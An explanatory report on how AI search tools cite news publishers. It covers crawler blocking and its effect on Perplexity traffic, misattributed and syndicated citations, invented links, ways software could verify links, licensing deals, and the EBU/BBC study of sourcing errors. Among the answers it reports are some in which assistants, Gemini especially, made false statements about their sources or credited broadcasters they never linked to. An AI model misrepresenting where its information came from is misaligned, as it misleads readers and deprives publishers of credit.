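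OpenAI and Perplexity did better in a later check by the Tow Center. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) reports that the ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity interfaces declined to retrieve an MIT Technology Review article, saying the magazine had blocked their crawlers. The check covered only one article and requested its full text, which is more than a tool needs to name a source. AI browsers that act on a user's behalf have since made it harder for publishers to control who reads their pages.

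### Whether blocking reduces citations

Later research suggests that blocks do work, though to different degrees. Google's opt-out, Google-Extended, appears to be very effective. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through Google Search, the AI Overviews that appear above its results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that Google Search and AI Overviews each retrieved for at least 20 queries. All 21, including the New York Times, USA Today and National Geographic, blocked Google-Extended.

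AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and subject. This is puzzling, because Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. Sites that block may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the result doesn't establish that blocking reduces citations.

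In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) estimated how blocking Perplexity affected visits to publishers' sites. They reconstructed the robots.txt history of 8,082 news and media sites from web archives and combined it with monthly traffic estimates from the analytics company SEMrush. Publishers blocked Perplexity at different times, so the researchers could compare the change at each site after its block with the change over the same months at sites that had not blocked it. The two groups had followed similar trends before the blocks.

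The outcome they measured was the logarithm of one plus the number of visits from Perplexity. Blocking lowered it by 0.61 to 0.65, depending on the method. Since *e*^−0.61 is about 0.54 and *e*^−0.65 about 0.52, this corresponds to a fall of 46 to 48 percent. (The percentage is less exact for small sites with few or no visits in a month, where adding one makes a real difference.)

A block therefore reduced a typical site's visits from Perplexity by about half. The remaining visits are consistent with Perplexity's policy of indexing blocked headlines and with the Tow Center's finding that Perplexity could still identify some blocked articles. The drop also fits the Press Gazette figure, because a newspaper as large as the New York Times could lose half of its visits and still rank first. But visits are only an indirect measure of citations, since most readers don't click.

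By December 2025, 2,331 of the sites had blocked Perplexity at some point and 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT, counting only blocks on search and user-request programs. Newspapers made up 26 percent of the sample but at least 47 percent of the sites blocking each of the five platforms studied. Sites that the rating organization Media Bias/Fact Check scores high or very high for factual reporting made up 54.5 percent of the sample but at least 85 percent of the blockers. As these sites blocked ChatGPT and Perplexity, the average factual rating of the sites still open to them fell.

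Much of the traffic that publishers lost by blocking crawlers went to their competitors. When the traffic-weighted share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by ten percentage points, a site's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52 percent. Large publishers block crawlers most often, so the gains went mainly to large publishers that did not block them.

A publisher may want to keep its articles out of AI training without giving up citations. In October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared robots.txt signal for refusing AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). A publisher will write "__usage_ai-training" in place of a crawler's name. Microsoft will honor the signal from February 1, 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and is leaving its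 separate search controls in place (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). At Google, the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a publisher that refuses training this way will lose those citations.

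## Wrong sources, broken links and licensing partners

A citation in the Tow Center's test could fail because the tool named the wrong article, linked to a copy of the right one, or gave a broken link. These failures harm readers and publishers in different ways.

### Excerpts credited to the wrong source

DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article. Misattribution is the most misleading failure for readers, because the link may work and lead to a real news story on the same subject. The publisher of the excerpt loses the credit and the visit. The wrongly credited publisher may gain a visit, but it also appears responsible for something it never published.

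Citation errors can damage a publisher's reputation. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, says that 42 percent of UK adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors. This evidence is indirect because the survey asked about errors in summaries, and people may not act as they predict.

### Copies of the right article

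Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies, republished on other sites with permission, for three of the ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, which was a Perplexity partner at the time. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy for one of the ten. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

Readers lose little when they reach a faithful copy, but the original publisher loses the visit and any advertising income or new subscriber it might have brought. If the publisher has opted out, the copy also means that its work still appears in the answers, under another site's name.

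Tools can easily pick a copy, because its text matches the excerpt as well as the original does. A paywall may also lead them to cite a free page instead. Bridgman and Owen asked AI models about 140 Canadian articles and found that the models covered the content of paywalled articles almost as often as free ones (64 and 70 percent). Bridgman and Owen attribute this mainly to free versions of the same stories at other outlets.

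The Tow Center researchers don't say whether a working link to a syndicated copy counted as a correct URL. If it didn't, at least three of Perplexity Pro's errors on the ten Tribune excerpts still gave the reader a working link to the right story.

### Links that lead nowhere

Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses also had such links. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage, so readers reached the right site but had to search for the article.

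If each of Grok 3's 154 dead links was in a different answer, they account for all but about 34 of its roughly 188 wrong answers. The researchers don't report how many of those answers named the right article, so readers can't tell how often Grok 3 found the source and got only the URL wrong.

When a link is dead, the publisher loses a visit and the reader loses a way to check the answer. A dead link can also make it look as if the publisher deleted a story. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK raised this concern in the EBU report, after AI assistants produced plausible links that didn't exist. An invented address can even suggest a false fact. In an example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the report, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", although the EU has no official policy of that name.

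A language model can make up a web address because it writes links the way it writes sentences, choosing a likely next piece of text at each step. News addresses often follow a pattern. Those of the Belgian broadcaster VRT, for instance, typically contain the date and a few words about the story. For the invented Harbor Bridge story in the Eastport Courier, a model could combine the newspaper's domain, the date and the words "council-votes-to-close-harbor-bridge". If the newspaper had used "harbor-bridge-closing" instead, the link would fail.

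Other addresses are impossible to guess. Many BBC article addresses end in a dozen apparently random letters and digits, which a model would have to copy exactly, so a tool can identify an article correctly and still give a dead link. A homepage address is much shorter and appears far more often in training data, which may explain why Grok 2 got that part right.

A link can lead to an error page because the tool invented the address or because the publisher moved or deleted the page. Deleted originals probably explain few of the failures, since every original article appeared in Google's results when the researchers chose the excerpts.

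### How software could check links

A company could run several automatic checks before showing a link:

1. **Look for the address in the search log.** If the tool never retrieved the page, the model may have made up the address. Strauss and colleagues did this with recorded conversations and found that 7 percent of the citations from GPT-4o models were missing from the logs. Some may have been real pages, because OpenAI appears to share only part of its logs, but OpenAI itself could check the full record.
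2. **Request the page.** A website normally returns the code 404 when a page doesn't exist. The check isn't perfect, because some sites send a success code with their error pages, and a site that blocks the tool may refuse a link that works for readers.
3. **Search the page for the excerpt.** This would catch a working link to the wrong article, provided the tool can read the page.
4. **Look for a canonical tag.** This is a line in a page's code that gives the preferred address. On a republished article it may point to the original, although not every site uses it that way.

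Checking whether each link opened would have caught most or all of Grok 3's 154 dead links, but it would not have caught working links to the wrong story. It also would not have supplied the correct links.

A better design is to have the model write a source number instead of a web address, and have ordinary software insert the address saved during retrieval. Strauss and colleagues recommend something similar, in which each retrieved document keeps a fixed identifier from the search to the final citation. The model could still choose the wrong number, but it could no longer make up an address, and the software could immediately detect a number with no matching source.

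### What licensing deals supply

Licensing deals could in principle prevent some of these failures, because they often give an AI company articles and their details without a crawler. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (May 2024) described such a deal between OpenAI and the Financial Times. OpenAI would get the newspaper's free and paywalled content to help train its models, and ChatGPT would answer questions with summaries of the newspaper's articles and links to them. Perplexity shared revenue with publishers in its publisher program.

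Such deals were already common when the Tow Center ran its test. *Platforms and Publishers*, an online tracker, listed 100 confirmed deals between technology companies and publishers as of February 19, 2025, covering an estimated 704 news brands.

Even with a supply of a publisher's articles, an AI search tool may not use them to answer a particular question. It still has to search them, recognize the match and attach the right URL. Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, told the Tow Center researchers that the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not committed to 100 percent accuracy.

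### Time and the San Francisco Chronicle

Time had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the most accurately identified publishers in the test, although no tool from either company identified all ten Time excerpts correctly. ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, even though the newspaper allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI. For that one excerpt, ChatGPT named the publisher but gave no URL. Hearst declined to comment.

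Nine failures out of ten for one partner, the Chronicle, are enough to support one of the study's main findings, that deals provided "no guarantee of accurate citation". The claim in one of the article's headings is stronger: deals "didn't mean publishers were cited more accurately". This is about the average effect of deals, which ten excerpts per publisher can't settle.

One problem is chance, since ChatGPT's underlying success rate on Chronicle articles could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. Suppose a deal raised a publisher's success rate from 30 to 50 percent, a large improvement. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 93 excerpts with a deal and 93 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the 5 percent significance level.

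Comparing Time with the Chronicle would be unfair even with thousands of excerpts. Time is a national magazine and the Chronicle a regional newspaper, so other sites may quote and republish Time more often. The licensing deals may also have differed in what they supplied, or in whether the technical connection was already working in February 2025.

A sounder method would compare the same publishers across tools. Suppose ChatGPT identifies six of ten excerpts from an OpenAI partner and three of ten from a similar publisher without a deal. If a tool whose maker has no deal with either publisher also scores six and three, the partner's articles are probably just easier to find. If that tool scores three and three, the deal is a more likely explanation. The Tow Center's data cover all 20 publishers on all eight tools, so anyone could attempt this comparison, but the small number of excerpts would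 leave the answer uncertain.

Howard expected the tools to improve. He told the researchers that his standard reply to complaints about the tools was, "Today is the worst that the product will ever be." He also said that anyone who expected free products to be 100 percent accurate had only themselves to blame. Howard's company has agreements with two of the AI companies, but he insisted that publishers need to know where and how their brands appear.

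OpenAI said it helps 400 million weekly ChatGPT users discover publishers' work through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". It also said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. It didn't address the researchers' specific findings or give figures showing any improvement in accuracy.

### Sourcing in answers to ordinary news questions

The EBU and BBC study tested a more typical use of AI tools. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In each prompt, the broadcasters also asked the assistant to use their own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally blocked AI tools lifted their blocks during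 the test, so those blocks can't have caused the failures.

Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent and a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and false statements about where information came from.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
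|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the answers with sourcing problems. The other three assistants have such problems in an average of 18 percent of their answers, so the overall rate of 31 percent is a poor estimate for any of the four.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and in 54 percent it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4 percent of its answers. For example, Gemini credited CBC News with an account of what caused the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. The researchers suspect that Gemini named the broadcaster because the request asked for the broadcaster's sources. If so, its 72 percent may overstate the problem for people who don't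 make such a request. The request is less likely to explain the missing links, since asking for sources should encourage a tool to provide them.

An earlier BBC round in December 2024 allows a rough comparison over six months. Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10 and 15 percent for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Copilot improved the most, from 27 to 10 percent. Gemini stayed at about 47 percent. The earlier round used paid versions of the other three assistants, so the switch to free versions could explain their improvement only if the free versions were better at sourcing.

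Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, criticized the report on his website. He said it faults ChatGPT for naming Francis as the current pope, but ChatGPT correctly answered Leo XIV when he asked. He objected that the report treats factual statements as editorializing, including one that Trump calculated his tariffs with "his own, politically motivated formula". He also said that the evidence didn't support the report's call to give publishers more control over their content, and that the broadcasters may have an interest in overstating the problem.

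The objection about the pope is weak, because a correct answer on another occasion doesn't make the one from May 28, 2025 right. On editorializing, Downes overlooks the report's criticism of attribution. Perplexity cited two articles from the German broadcaster ZDF for the statement about tariffs, but neither contained that description, so the wording was misattributed even if it was fair comment.

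His other two points are stronger. The broadcasters' own journalists rated answers that often cited their employers, and the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14 to 51 percent across organizations. Differences in how strict the journalists were may explain part of that range. The broadcasters also lifted their blocks for the test, so it couldn't show whether more control over access would improve the answers.

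No newer round appears to have replaced the study. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. The study's report says the method takes too much of journalists' time to serve as a regular benchmark without further development.

### Pages that tools read but do not cite

A publisher can also lose credit when a tool uses its page without mentioning it. The Tow Center's test couldn't detect this because the researchers saw only the answers. Strauss and colleagues had search logs for their conversations from March and April 2025, and compared the pages in the logs with the pages the tools cited.

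Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Gemini visited a median of four and gave no clickable citation in 92 percent of answers. GPT-4o appeared to cite everything it read, with a median of two pages visited and two cited, but the researchers think its logs list only the pages it cited.

These figures may overstate how often the tools fail to credit publishers. The researchers treated every page in a log as relevant, but a tool that finds the same fact on ten pages doesn't necessarily need to link to all ten. They also collected the answers through the companies' interfaces for software developers. In the EBU study, which used the consumer product, 42 percent of Gemini's answers lacked a direct link, less than half the share that Strauss and colleagues found. The questions and model versions differed too, but how a company displays sources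 may matter as much as what the model retrieves.

### Deals and disputes since the test

None of these later studies shows whether licensing partners get better citations. Strauss and colleagues didn't take licensing into account, and Bridgman and Owen studied Canada, where no news organization had a comparable deal. The EBU report contains one hint that a publisher's relationship with an AI company might matter. Radio-Canada found that 58 percent of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were Wikipedia pages. The report suggests this may be because Radio-Canada's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence for that.

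Any future study will have to account for how AI companies choose their partners. One person the Reuters Institute interviewed said OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Search tools may find large publishers more easily, so partners could get better citations even if the deals had no effect.

The Tow Center launched a tracker of these relationships in December 2025, when nearly twenty media groups had licensing deals with OpenAI, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). By late October 2026, Google had signed deals with more than 400 publications through a pilot program that pays for content to develop AI features, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar report in Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*. Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the large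 deals of earlier years nevertheless seem to be slowing down.

Many publishers are partners of some AI companies and opponents of others. USA Today Co. has a licensing agreement with Perplexity and joined Microsoft's content marketplace as a launch partner, but in October 2026 it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, seeking more than $250 million. A study of partners would therefore have to classify each pair of publisher and AI company separately.

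Some newer deals also tie payment to use, which gives publishers a financial interest in accurate citations. Perplexity set up a $42.5 million pool to pay publishers whose work people encounter through its Comet browser. It says payments will depend partly on how often an outlet's content appears in the browser's AI search results. If Perplexity counts appearances by web address, a publisher could lose income whenever the tool cites a copy on another site.
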